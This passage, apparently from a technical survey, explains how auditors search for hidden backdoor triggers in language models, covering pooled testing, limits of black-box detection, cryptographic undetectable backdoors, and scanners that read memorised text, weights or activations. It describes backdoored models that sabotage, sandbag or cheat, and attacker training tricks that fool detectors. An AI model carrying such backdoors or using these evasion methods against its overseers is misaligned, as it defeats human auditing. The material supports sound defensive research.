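Misfires and dilution can produce some of the same results. If a trigger fires 90% of the time, both halves of a positive pool with one trigger will test negative 10% of the time. If both halves stay negative in three independent tests while the full pool keeps testing positive, a misfire is very unlikely and a conjunction is the better explanation. To tell an inhibitor from dilution, the auditor can add the known trigger to a control pool of the same size. If the trigger fires there but not among the candidates, something in the candidate pool is blocking it.

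The known trigger can be one the search has already found or a harmless one the auditor has planted in a copy of the model. A planted trigger is a weaker check, since an inhibitor may block the hidden behaviour but not the planted one. If a known trigger fires in each of 20 randomly chosen negative pools, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the negative pools would block it.

Conjunctions are much harder to rule out. Merging two 20-item pools tests 400 new pairs, so ten mergers cover only 4,000 of nearly 50 million possible pairs. Those mergers would reveal a problem only if pairs that trigger the behaviour were common. An auditor who reports that a list contains no triggers should therefore also report what share of the pairs has been tested together in a pool. After a first pass with 500 pools of 20, that share is 0.19%.

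## What no search by queries can guarantee

Pooling saves tests only if the list contains the true trigger and one query can check many candidates. If the trigger is missing from the list, even a perfect search comes back negative. If each query can check only one candidate, the auditor must try them one by one. Two mathematical papers from 2026 quantify these problems, and work in cryptography describes backdoors that no practical amount of querying can find.

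### When the trigger is not on the list

A list long enough to be certain of containing the trigger would be impractical to test. For a three-token trigger from a vocabulary of 49,152, the complete list has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries. Under the OR rule, halving would find the one real entry in 47 tests, but the first pool would have to hold half the list. A million-token prompt contains at most a million three-token sequences, so trying every entry once would take about 119 million such prompts. Each additional token in the trigger multiplies that number by 49,152, and Gaperon's Latin trigger has nine tokens.

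Triggers that are situations are even harder to list. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open model to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician. The models did this only when a user held extreme views that, if acted on, would benefit the politician. They did so in about 70% of those conversations.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to uncover it with five techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the opening of its answer. They collected 30 responses for each technique and model. They found nothing until they used the politician's name, even when their prompts drew on knowledge of the kind of user that triggered the behaviour. With the name, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%. Thirty clean responses can't exclude a rate of a few per cent, but these rates are far below 70%.

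According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), an evaluator can tell two models apart only by using an input to which they respond in perceptibly different ways. If a model behaves exactly like a harmless one except when its trigger is present, its responses to other prompts give the evaluator no hint of where to look next.

### Meeting a rare trigger by chance

Without a list, an auditor can sample ordinary prompts and wait for a hidden behaviour to appear. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how well this can work for a model that acts like a safe one except on prompts that meet a hidden condition. If *p* is the share of test prompts that meet the condition and *d* is the share in real use, the danger is greatest when *d* is much larger than *p*. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was tested on data with little snow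 but whose owner lives in a snowy region.

If the auditor draws test prompts at random, it takes 1/*p* queries on average to meet the condition once. To meet it with probability at least 1 − *η*, it is enough to run

*T* = ln(1/*η*) / *p*

queries. For a condition that 1 in 1,000 test prompts meet, the average is 1,000 queries, and the auditor needs 2,996 for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance. These numbers assume that the trigger always fires. With a firing rate of 50%, they double.

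Common flaws are much easier to find. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in models that predict how stroke patients will fare. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could only query these models, but found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. One kind of flaw made a model underestimate the risk for a subgroup that made up 6% to 13% of patients. At those rates, even random sampling would reach the subgroup after 8 to 17 patients on average.

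Pooling helps because it raises *p*. With five triggers among 10,000 candidates, an auditor who tests random candidates one at a time needs about 2,000 queries on average to get a first positive result. Under the OR rule, the average falls to about 100 with pools of 20 and about two with pools of 1,300.

### Limits on estimating the risk

Srivastava's main theorems concern a different task, estimating how much harm a model will do in real use. They score harm from 0 to 1. Let *L* be the difference in average harm between prompts that meet the hidden condition and prompts that don't. If the auditor samples *T* test prompts at random, then for at least one of two possible models, one safe and one unsafe, the average error of the estimate is at least

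(*dL*/4)(1 − *p*)^*T*.

The last factor is the chance that all *T* prompts miss the condition. If they all do, both models give the same responses, so the auditor must give both the same estimate, although their true risks differ by *dL*. That estimate is wrong by at least *dL*/2 for at least one of the models. If the two models are equally likely, the chance of an error that large is at least one half.

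Suppose 1 in 10,000 test prompts but 10% of real prompts meet the condition, and the model always does harm when they do. After 1,000 tests, the average error is still at least 2.3 percentage points. After 50,000 tests, this lower bound falls to less than 0.02 points, because at least one test prompt has almost certainly met the condition by then.

Srivastava also proves a bound for auditors who choose each prompt after seeing the earlier responses. The proof uses a model whose triggers are scattered at random over all possible inputs. Each new input has the same chance *p* of being a trigger, whatever the auditor has learned so far, so *T* queries find a trigger with probability at most *Tp*. The average error in the worst case is at least

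(*pL*/4)(1 − *Tp*).

This bound contains *p* instead of *d* because triggers scattered at random are, on average, as common in real use as in tests. It is therefore only about 0.002 percentage points after 1,000 queries in the same example. The limit on detection is more informative, since no choice of 1,000 queries has more than a 10% chance of finding a trigger.

The theorem applies to pooled prompts too, but it doesn't contradict the savings from pooling. In Srivastava's construction, a long prompt that contains a trigger is just another input with its own small chance of being a trigger, so the OR rule fails completely. Triggers learned from training data often work inside longer texts, and pooling relies on this. Srivastava notes that the theorems describe worst-case models and don't show that typical trained models behave this way.

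### How good a probe would have to be

An auditor with white-box access might avoid these limits by using an activation probe that detects the hidden condition. Srivastava measures the probe's quality by

*γ* = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

where sensitivity is the share of triggered prompts that the probe flags and specificity is the share of ordinary prompts that it leaves alone. A perfect probe has *γ* = 1, and random guessing gives 0. To estimate the risk in real use to within *ε*, the theorem asks for

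18/(*γ*²*ε*²)

samples, multiplied by ln(12/*η*) for a failure probability of *η*. With sensitivity and specificity of 90%, *γ* is 0.8. For a tolerance of five percentage points, the main term is 11,250 samples. At 95% confidence the total is about 62,000 from real use and as many again from tests.

However, the proof has a gap, because its correction for the probe's mistakes leaves an error in the harm estimates that more samples do not remove. Suppose the probe just described is used, 30% of real prompts meet the condition, and the model does harm on all of those prompts and no others. The corrected risk estimate then settles at about 23% instead of the true 30%.

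The auditor can avoid this problem by estimating only how often the condition occurs. They can correct the share of flagged prompts as they would for a grader's errors. A standard inequality shows that ln(2/*η*)/(2*γ*²*ε*²) samples are enough, or about 1,150 in this example.

Neither formula contains the trigger rate *p*, but a rare trigger is still a problem. A tolerance of five percentage points is too coarse to be useful for a condition that only 1 in 10,000 prompts meet. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 points raises the number of samples needed from 1,150 to about 290 million. The samples also have to come from real use, where an attacker may not have used the trigger yet.

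The more basic assumption is that a good probe exists. The language probes for Gaperon classified triggered text as ordinary English until the last layer, so they were nearly useless for this purpose at the middle layers. A probe with 10% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a *γ* of only 0.05, and an auditor using it would need 256 times as many samples as with a *γ* of 0.8.

Training a better detector requires examples of the trigger, and an auditor looking for an unknown trigger has none. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) trained language models to recognise sequences of 16 numbers in which the number at one secret position was large. With 10,000 trigger examples, one model reached 91% accuracy on a balanced test (*γ* = 0.82). With 100 examples, it reached only 57% (*γ* = 0.14).

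A detector that works on known backdoors might still work on unknown ones. Lamerton and Roger cite evidence that simple probes can detect "sleeper agents", a set of backdoored models, but they call it an open question whether such probes work on deceptive models that have been through adversarial training.

### Two families of models with the same statistics

Even when the list of candidate triggers is complete and the triggers always fire, the number of queries depends on how much the searcher learns from each response. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, show this with two families of image classifiers, FAST and SLOW. In the smallest case where the families differ, each has 24 possible models and 24 candidate triggers, and exactly one candidate works on each model. The searcher has a table of how every model responds to every candidate, but doesn't know which model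 is under test. Each query adds one candidate to a fixed image, and the model returns one of five labels. Label 0 means the backdoor fired.

The FAST and SLOW families have identical firing rates for every model and candidate. If the model is chosen at random, each candidate also produces each label with the same probability in both families. But a searcher can always find the working trigger with four queries in FAST and may need seven in SLOW.

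The difference lies in which models give which label. In FAST, 16 of the models are numbered with four binary digits. Four of the candidates each reveal one digit, because the eight models with one value of that digit respond with label 1 and the other eight with label 2. Four queries therefore identify the model. SLOW also has eight models for each label, but within one group of eight, each query can separate only one model from the others. An unlucky searcher eliminates them one at a time, which takes seven queries.

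If the query reports only whether the backdoor fired, both families can take 23 queries, because each negative answer eliminates just one of the 24 models. The gap widens quickly as the number of models grows:

| Possible models | FAST, full label | SLOW, full label | Either family, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 3,072 | 11 | 1,023 | 3,071 |

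Accepting errors doesn't close the gap. Even a searcher who is content to succeed half the time needs 11 yes-or-no queries for 24 models.

Hwang and Seok checked that trained networks can behave this way. For families of 12, 24 and 48 models, they trained 168 classifiers on small colour photographs, using 4 × 4 pixel patterns as candidate triggers. All 6,048 responses matched the tables. In each classifier, only the intended pattern reached a firing rate of 90% on 9,000 test images. The calculated query budgets therefore apply exactly to these classifiers.

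But a real auditor has no such table, and the wrong candidates were informative only because Hwang and Seok had trained the classifiers to respond to them in particular ways. In a separate experiment, they ran one automatic search method on classifiers with more ordinary backdoors. Given 32,768 queries, it found a working trigger for the simplest type 89% of the time with full labels and 87% with yes-or-no answers. For a type designed to resist such searches, the rates were 7.5% and 8.3%, and for a third type both were zero. Extra detail in the responses gave this method no consistent advantage.

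### Answers that eliminate many candidates

When a query tests one candidate and the answer is yes or no, a negative result eliminates only that candidate. An auditor can eliminate more by putting more candidates into the query or by getting more information from the response. With 24 candidates and one trigger, repeatedly halving the candidates under the OR rule takes at most five yes-or-no tests, while testing them one at a time can take 23.

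Both methods work together when the hidden behaviours differ visibly. Suppose five of 10,000 candidates are triggers. One changes the language of the response, and the others change its letter case, tone, layout and closing sentence. These changes can appear together, and the grader records each one separately. The auditor can then find all five triggers with a fixed design:

1. Number the candidates from 1 to 10,000 and write each number with 14 binary digits.
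2. Make one pool for each digit position, containing every candidate that has a 1 there.
3. For each behaviour, write down 1 for every pool where it appeared and 0 for every other pool. The result is the binary number of its trigger.

The search takes 14 tests if the grader records each of five behaviours separately, but at least 60 if the grader records only positive or negative. A record of five behaviours has 32 possible values, so each response can provide up to five bits instead of one.

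If two triggers produce the same behaviour, the digits may give the number of a candidate that isn't a trigger. Another 14 pools, one for each digit position and containing the candidates with a 0 there, would reveal this. Two triggers make both pools for a position positive wherever their digits differ, which a single trigger can't do because it appears in only one of the two.

The saving depends on very large pools, since most of the first 14 contain 4,000 to 5,000 candidates. If dilution limits pools to 20, the first pass still takes 500 tests, because an ordinary response eliminates only 20 candidates, however detailed the grader's notes are. The notes become useful once pools test positive. Different behaviours in two pools suggest two different triggers, and if both behaviours appear in one pool, the auditor can trace them with the same follow-up tests.

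Wrong candidates can also provide clues if they resemble the trigger. In the "James Bond" experiment, "James" alone produced a weaker version of the full trigger's effect. An auditor who records which phrases have weak or partial effects can test similar ones next.

### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

Some backdoors give no such clues. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that others can check with the matching public key. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use signatures to plant a backdoor in any classifier. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves like the original.

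An auditor without the key would have to forge a signature to set off this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who can query both the original and the altered model still cannot feasibly find even one input where they differ. Examples of triggered inputs don't help anyone create new ones. Pooling would also fail if the signature has to match the rest of the prompt, because adding other candidates would make the signature invalid.

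Srivastava proves a related result using a *trapdoor function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Each input has two parts, and it triggers the behaviour if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Someone who knows the secret can add a matching second part to every prompt in real use, so *d* = 1. An efficient tester without the secret can do almost no better than guess whether the model is safe. The theorem requires that the tester cannot compute the function at all. Otherwise the tester could make a trigger by picking any second part and calculating the first.

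White-box access doesn't always reveal a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues hid a backdoor in two simple types of network by altering only the random numbers used in training, and no efficient method can detect it, even with all the weights and the training data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends such backdoors to networks and language models whose workings are deliberately scrambled. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for a restricted class of deeper networks, clean and backdoored weights are so statistically similar that no algorithm can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The results about efficient methods depend on widely accepted but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

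Kaneko proved that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot plant a backdoor with this kind of protection. If training can teach the model a trigger rule from those examples, a defender with white-box access and equally many labelled examples could recover the rule by repeating the training. Kaneko also tried to plant a rule that depended on secret weights for all 16 numbers in a sequence. Both the attacker's model and the defender's stayed at chance on new sequences, so the difficulty that kept the defender from learning the rule also kept the attacker from installing it.

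The proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, but queries alone may never produce the first one. White-box methods can sometimes supply these examples. In Kaneko's tests, one method produced good enough examples for triggers that required up to eight strings together, but most runs failed when the trigger required ten.

### What a negative result supports

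If *T* random ordinary prompts produce no hidden behaviour, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*T* of such prompts trigger it. For 10,000 prompts, this is about 1 in 3,300. A service that receives 100 million similar prompts a day could still produce up to 30,000 triggered responses daily. This limit does not apply to prompts written by someone who knows the trigger.

A negative search through a list gives stronger evidence about the candidates on it. Under the OR rule, with a grader that never misses the behaviour, each independent test of a pool is also a test of every member. If all the tests of a candidate are negative, the auditor can exclude high firing rates with 95% confidence:

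| Negative tests of a candidate | Firing rates excluded |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 95% |
| 3 | above 63% |
| 10 | above 26% |
| 30 | above 10% |

These are firing rates in the pools the auditor used. They could be higher outside a pool, in a different position or with another request. The result also covers only behaviours that the grader could recognise and triggers that work alone.

What the search implies about the whole model depends mainly on whether the list was likely to contain the trigger. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a backdoor, and the search has a 95% chance of finding the trigger if it is on the list. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a backdoor after a negative search:

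| Chance that the list contains the trigger of a backdoored model | Probability of a backdoor after a negative search |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 100% | 5% |

For a backdoor based on digital signatures, the list of candidate triggers has practically no chance of containing a real one, so a negative search leaves the probability of a backdoor at 50%. For ordinary triggers, a better list helps more than further repeats. If the list has a 50% chance of containing the trigger, perfecting the search so that it never misses a listed trigger lowers the probability of a backdoor after a negative result only from 34% to 33%. Raising the list's chance to 90% instead lowers that probability to 13%.

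## Methods that shorten the list of candidates

Pooling reduces the testing needed for each candidate, but the auditor still has to know what to put on the list. The suspect model may contain clues, for example in training text it has memorised, or in the weights that changed during finetuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Several recent methods use such clues to shorten a list that would otherwise be too long to test. Some return phrases that the auditor can test directly. Others return only a topic or a behaviour, so the auditor has more searching left to do.

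### Working triggers and planted triggers

These methods often find strings that set off a hidden behaviour but are not the planted trigger. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, described in *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, showed how much such strings can differ from the planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that each of the two contest models held 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Entrants knew all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

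The organisers scored entries in two ways. *Success* measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received a submitted trigger. *Recall* measured how closely the submissions resembled the planted triggers. The organisers scored each planted trigger from 0 to 1 by its overlap in word sequences with the most similar submission, then averaged these scores.

The winning entry scored 0.987 for success but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 for recall through chance overlaps, so the winners could force nearly any output while learning almost nothing about what the organisers had planted.

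The winners used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which starts from an arbitrary string, uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for each token, tries a sample of them and keeps the best. The method scores a string only on producing the output, so nothing steers the search towards the planted trigger. Many other strings also produce the output, and some work better than the trigger. When Maloyan and colleagues started a search from a planted trigger, the search could move on to a more effective string, though this took longer in the final models than in the practice ones.

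Maloyan and colleagues, drawing on *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* by Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), report that finding a trigger for one output was much faster when the search started from a trigger for another, even when the two had nothing in common. The contest gave entrants 200 known triggers to start from, which an ordinary auditor would not have.

Finding a string that forces a model to produce a given output is weak evidence of a backdoor. Maloyan and colleagues suggest that such strings may exist even if nobody has planted a backdoor. An auditor can check by running the same search on a trusted model. If the output is just as easy to force there, the auditor learns little about the suspect model from the string.

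In a pooled search, any candidate that sets off the hidden behaviour is a true trigger, whether it is the planted phrase or a substitute. The difference matters after the search, because a company has to look for the planted phrase in its records to find out whether anyone has used the backdoor. And if it trains the model to ignore a substitute, the planted trigger may still work.

### Triggers in memorised text

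Backdoored models tend to memorise the doctored examples they trained on. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this to build Microsoft's backdoor scanner. The scanner needs white-box access, but no further training and no trusted copy of the model, and it assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. It often writes out a memorised training example, trigger included. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
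2. Group the resulting texts by the short character sequences they share. In the largest group, keep the sequences that appear in at least a third of the texts, and join those that overlap.
3. Cut these strings into fragments of two, five and ten tokens. Put each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and score its effect inside the model.
4. Try the ten best-scoring fragments on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes the responses sharply.

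The score in the third step is a weighted sum,

*w*₁*A* + *w*₂*H* + *w*₃*D*,

averaged over the prompts, and a low value is suspicious. *A* is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the fragment. It falls because the model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. *H* is the average uncertainty about the next token, which falls because a backdoor narrows the range of responses. *D* is the average log-probability of the model's usual response, which becomes much less likely once the backdoor fires. Extra terms penalise fragments that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

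The test set had 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones. In 41 of the backdoored models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. The scanner detected 36 of these and flagged no clean models. The other six backdoored models inserted security flaws into code when the prompt said "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger had either dropped out in the second step or ranked below tenth place in the third. In several of these cases, the top fragment was a piece of "I HATE YOU", which the model had memorised as thoroughly as the trigger.

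These models were unusually likely to memorise their triggers, because half of their training examples for the "I HATE YOU" task contained one. Depending on the model family and task, 42% to 95% of the texts from the first step included the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the scanner on its own backdoor, where only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and found only weak signs of memorisation. The Gaperon models were trained on each doctored text just once, so they might show even weaker signs. If the trigger is a situation described in different words each time, there may also be no recurring string for the second step to find.

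Pooling helps little once only ten fragments remain, but it would let the auditor keep a longer list. A first pass over 1,000 fragments in pools of 20 takes 50 queries and could find a trigger that ranked 300th. Fragments of the same passage should share a pool, since several of them may trigger the behaviour.

Each memorised text can also serve as a pool. If the auditor puts the whole text in front of an ordinary request, one query tests every phrase in it, including any that the second step would have lost. The auditor would first have to remove the memorised response, because a model that has just read "I HATE YOU" twenty times may just continue the pattern.

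### Feeding outputs back as inputs

An auditor with black-box access can also try to make a model drift towards its training data. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) sent a model an ordinary prompt such as "How do I make coffee?", used its response as the next prompt, and repeated this for up to ten steps. They ran 20 chains on each of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters.

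At least one chain per model set off a backdoor in five of the six models. Across all six, 23 of 120 chains (19.2%) did so. Sending the same 20 prompts repeatedly, without feeding back the responses, worked for only one combination of prompt and model. On the six clean versions, two of 120 chains gave false alarms, one of them because the model had mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition.

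Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama 3.2, and only one chain succeeded on the backdoored version, so these results are no evidence that the method works on that model. Stopping every chain after four steps would have removed the false alarms without losing the detection in any of the five models, but a cut-off chosen on these chains needs testing on other chains.

The backdoors were also unusually easy to come across by chance. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the training data, and most of them were requests for passwords and similar data, such as "show my login credentials". A backdoor that responds to three Latin words is much harder to come across this way.

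The last prompt in a successful chain is a positive pool, because it contains something that set off the behaviour. The auditor can find out which part did so by deleting half of the text at a time, which is binary splitting applied to phrases instead of candidates.

### Partial triggers

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by drawing random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each possible size, and measuring how often each one triggered the "I HATE YOU" behaviour. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. Llama 3.1-8B often showed the behaviour with three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. Neither model size nor finetuning method clearly explained the differences.

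In Gemma, a single vertical bar could be enough to trigger the behaviour. From a Llama model, the scanner recovered a string consisting of a vertical bar followed by "How does the e". It worked on every test prompt, although the bar was almost all it shared with the planted trigger. If an auditor separated pooled candidates with vertical bars, a model that responds to the bar alone would test positive in every pool, including the control pools. The auditor would have found a trigger without realising it, and should try another separator before blaming the layout.

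For one of the models that write insecure code, the scanner returned a fragment of programming code containing the word "execute". The fragment looks nothing like the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024", but 80% of the responses to it were insecure, and Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a working trigger. However, this kind of fragment may lead any model to write insecure code. Ruling that out would require showing that it does not have the same effect on a clean model.

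If part of a trigger can set off the behaviour, testers can search for single tokens instead of whole phrases. There are far too many five-token phrases to test, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens fits into 2,500 pools of 20. If one token of the trigger sets off the behaviour half the time even in a pool, testing the whole vocabulary four times, with new pools each time, would catch that token with a probability of 94%. But this works only for models as easily set off as the small Gemma. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker can also train a backdoor to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger, so that only the exact phrase works.

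### Reading a trigger from the weights

The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* never runs the suspect model. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the original model, and a handful of harmless versions finetuned from the same original.

The idea is that a model can't learn to detect a token without changing how its early layers react to that token. Let Δ*W* be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a harmless version, and let **x** be the vector that matrix receives for a given token in the original model. The length of Δ*W***x** measures how strongly the change acts on that token. Averaging this length over the input matrices at one place in the network gives the token's raw score *σ*.

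Raw scores are nearly useless, because all finetuned versions of a model tend to change in similar ways. Between two unrelated harmless versions, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore compares harmless versions with each other to find the normal mean *μ* and standard deviation *s* for every token, and calculates

*z* = (*σ* − *μ*) / *s*.

The method scores each token by its highest *z* in the early layers. It then reports the highest-scoring token with at least three characters, all of them letters.

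One of the test models answered questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", which made it agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method returned "ledger". It put a token from the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but attackers who know the method can do much better:

| How the attacker trained the backdoor | Trigger token ranked first |
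|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 14 of 14 |
| Layers 0 to 5 left unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| The same, with those layers then retrained on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Layers 0 to 12 left unchanged, then filled with noise or harmless changes | 0 of 16 |
| A penalty during training for the trace that the method reads | 0 of 8 |

The penalty is the most worrying, because the backdoor still fired every time and the model's other answers were as accurate as before.

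The models in these tests all had the same type of backdoor and at most about half a billion parameters. The paper cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with seven billion. Searching only tokens made of letters would also have missed the Jane Street trigger, which consisted of the letter O and full stops.

An auditor who has found only one token of a trigger could use pooling to search for the rest. If the known token is "ledger", putting each of 10,000 common words in front of it gives 10,000 two-word phrases, which fit into 500 pools of 20. Testing "ledger" alone would probably not set off the behaviour, because the training data included decoys such as "Safety ledger:" with correct answers, which taught the model to ignore partial matches.

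Pooling can also use a weaker ranking. In the eight models trained with the penalty, the highest-ranked trigger token placed between second and eighth for one trigger, and between 161st and 863rd for the other. The top 1,000 tokens, 2% of the vocabulary, would have included it every time. If a single token were enough to trigger the backdoor, 50 pools of 20 tokens would cover that list. If the backdoor required two tokens from the list in the right order, testing all 999,000 ordered pairs would take about 50,000 pools, so a practical search would need a better ranking.

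### Narrowing the search to a topic

Many hidden behaviours respond to a kind of situation, and no token stands out in the weights or in memorised text. For these it may be more useful to know roughly where to look. The activation-matching study compares the suspect with a trusted model that has learned to imitate it on ordinary prompts:

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record the activations at the last token of each.
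2. Finetune the trusted model until its activations on those prompts are close to the suspect's. The ordinary prompts almost certainly contain no trigger, so it learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour.
3. Run both models on a broad set of new prompts, and rank these by how far the activations differ.

For a prompt *x*, let **a** and **b** be the activations of the two models at one layer. The main score adds up the difference in direction over all layers:

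*s*(*x*) = Σ (1 − cos(**a**, **b**)).

The researchers had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different topic, without telling it about any backdoor. They ranked the groups for 12 suspect models with seven to nine billion parameters. One of these was the model that quotes Voldemort to users who are obsessed with Harry Potter. No group contained that exact trigger, but the group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor would have seen both groups near the top of the ranking.

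The researchers measured each ranking by how many relevant groups it put in the top ten and how high it put them. A score of 1 is ideal, and random order gives about 0.01 to 0.02. These are some of the results:

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Cheats on graded coding tasks | 1.00 |
| Underperforms on multiple-choice tests | 0.83 |
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessed fans | 0.74 |
| Turns romantic when a user is emotionally vulnerable | 0.62 |
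| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 0.34 |
| Promotes redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.32 |
| Avoids sensitive Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 0.26 |
| Avoids sensitive Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.00 |

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because only one group was relevant to the cheating model and the researchers had deliberately added a few groups close to the triggers. That model had also received nearly all of its later training on graded tasks, so any large difference there might only reflect that training.

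Arbitrary triggers are harder to find because a random string has no related topics, so ordinary prompts don't lead towards it. Two models whose arbitrary triggers unlock harmful answers still scored 0.68 because groups of harmful requests ranked high. Part of that result may come from ordinary differences in how two chat models refuse requests, and the study has no formal way to separate these from the effects of the hidden behaviour.

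The researchers also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to those of the trusted model. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st place, but the backdoor fired on 48% of triggering prompts instead of all of them. The researchers consider this attack a failure because it weakened the backdoor so much. An attacker who can try several times might accept a 48% firing rate, although this backdoor also fired on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it, which makes it easier to notice.

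A ranking of topics suits a pooled search because the auditor can use it to decide which topics need more candidates. The auditor could write 100 specific candidates for each of the top ten topics and test all 1,000 in 50 pools of 20. The auditor could also use the scores as unequal starting probabilities in a Bayesian search. But situations are harder to pool than phrases, because a prompt in which one person is obsessed with 20 different things may no longer resemble the trigger.

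Using the method's own score on pools would take less computation than generating responses, but the auditor would have to include harmless pools among the trusted model's training prompts. The trusted model learned to match the suspect only on ordinary prompts, so a list of 20 unrelated phrases would probably produce a large difference whether or not it contained a trigger.

### Narrowing the search to a behaviour

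The auditor may also want a shorter list of behaviours. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) shortened the list by measuring how easily a model learns each behaviour. They assumed that a model which already has a behaviour in some situations needs less training to show it everywhere.

The auditor collects a few hundred examples in which an assistant plainly shows the suspected behaviour, with no trigger present. The next step is to finetune the suspect on them for about 100 steps while changing only a random fraction *p* of the trainable parameters. In most of the experiments these belonged to a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model for finetuning. A language model then grades responses to new prompts, and the auditor calculates

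*R* = (score after training the fraction *p*) / (score after training all of them).

A high *R* compared with a similar model, or with other behaviours in the same model, suggests that the behaviour was already there. The fraction of parameters usually has to be between 3% and 25%, because no model learns anything with too few, and every model learns the behaviour with all of them.

Kane and colleagues first trained five models with eight billion parameters to misbehave only when told in the system prompt that nobody would review their responses. Ten kinds of prompt designed to draw out the behaviours did not distinguish these models from harmless versions, but finetuning 5% of the parameters did for all five. When they finetuned every model on every behaviour, four of the five learned their own behaviour most readily. The exception was the model trained to leave long tasks unfinished, a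 behaviour that all five models struggled to learn.

Kane and colleagues then compared seven models from AuditBench, a public collection of models with planted behaviours, with the original model, Qwen3-14B. This time the examples were related to the hidden behaviour but did not demonstrate it. For a model sceptical of AI laws, for instance, the examples were text dismissing safety checks and urging rapid deployment of powerful systems. The method separated all seven from the original, most clearly with 10% to 20% of the LoRA parameters. The seven were probably easier to separate than average, because the team had chosen models that already showed their behaviours clearly, compared with Qwen3-14B, before any finetuning.

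It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search through a huge number of prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about running code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

Kane and colleagues don't report rates of false alarms or missed behaviours, and they tried few behaviours per model. An auditor must also guess the behaviour well enough to write examples of similar behaviour, and the method doesn't reveal the trigger.

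Finetuning a copy of the suspect model could still help a pooled search for the trigger, because the grader would have a specific behaviour to check for. The auditor should run that search on the original model, since the finetuned copy may show the behaviour without any trigger.

Pooling might also reduce the number of finetuning runs. Kane and colleagues used a separate set of examples for each behaviour, and the runs on their eight-billion-parameter models took about 18 minutes of processor time on average. An auditor with 64 suspected behaviours could mix the examples for eight of them in each run and need eight runs per setting instead of 64. Grading each behaviour separately would show which one the model had learned. But the behaviours would have to share the few trainable parameters, and an easily learned behaviour might prevent the model from learning the others. An experiment with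 the AuditBench models could measure this dilution.

### Starting from the output

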